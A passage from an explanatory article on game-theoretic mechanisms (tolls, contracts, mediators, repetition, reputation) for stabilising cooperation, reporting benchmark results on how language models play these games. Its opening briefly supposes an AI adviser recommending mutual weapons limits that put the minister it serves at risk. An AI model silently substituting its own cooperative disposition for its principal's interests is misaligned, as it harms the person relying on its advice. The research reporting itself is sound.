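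A cooperative disposition may be a poor fit for some jobs, even if the developer intended it. In the weapons scenario, the minister's worst outcome is for their side to accept limits while the rival accelerates. An adviser who recommends limits to increase the two sides' combined payoff is taking that risk on the minister's behalf, and should at least explain this to the minister.

### Making the good outcome stable

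A designer who doesn't want to rely on the players' dispositions can change the game. The price of stability indicates how much the game must change. In the stag hunt it is 1, so the players only need a reason to expect the better equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma and on Pigou's roads it is above 1, so reassurance can't make the best outcome stable.

In the road example, a toll is enough to improve the outcome. Suppose drivers on the narrow road pay a sum that they consider as bad as half an hour of travel. Taking the narrow road is then as bad as x + 1/2 hours of travel, while the wide road takes 1 hour, so drivers divide evenly and the average trip takes 45 minutes. Counting the toll, each driver is still as badly off as if the trip took an hour. The whole benefit is therefore the toll revenue, and drivers gain only if the authority returns it or spends it on them.

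In the prisoner's dilemma, the players could sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant action, so both players cooperate and neither has to pay.

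A mediator can achieve the same result without moving any money. Each player may delegate its decision to the mediator, who announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 3. A player who withdraws faces a defector and gets at most 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, so a player is never worse off for delegating.

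Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, contracts and mediation can each create a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs, and so can repetition if the game is likely enough to continue. The same is true of a reputation system in which players change partners but can see their new partner's past, including the past of that partner's earlier partners.

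However, it is still an equilibrium for players to reject the contract and defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, these mechanisms therefore reduce the price of stability from 3 to 1 but leave the price of anarchy at 3. The problem becomes one of equilibrium selection, as in the stag hunt. An authority that imposed the contract would also remove the bad equilibrium.

The six models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on one another's proposals. These are the average payoffs over the four games, on the scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

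| Mechanism | All models equally common | After the population adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition eliminated most of the remaining cooperation when there was no mechanism, but increased cooperation when there was one. The order of the middle rows is less certain than it looks, because results varied a lot between games, particularly for repetition. Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history.

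Payoffs under contracts were also uneven across models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This problem usually disappeared as the less cooperative models became rarer.

Cobben and colleagues tested five mechanisms by adding a description of each to their scenarios. A mediator raised the rate of reaching the best total payoff by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it by 3. Payments and penalties also improved outcomes, but payments lowered the rate of Nash play by 5 points and penalties lowered it by 2. If the researchers calculated that rate from the original payoffs, the fall doesn't show that the models ignored their incentives, because a large enough penalty for defecting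 makes cooperation an equilibrium of the new game. A tester therefore has to recalculate the deviation gains after every change to the rules.

In chicken, some of the mechanisms made outcomes worse. Both models went straight in 6 percent of games without a mechanism, 26 percent with messages, and 38 percent with contracts. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. That is the best response to a player who really will swerve, but it leads to the worst outcome when both sides reason the same way. All the models in both benchmarks came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle such promises differently.
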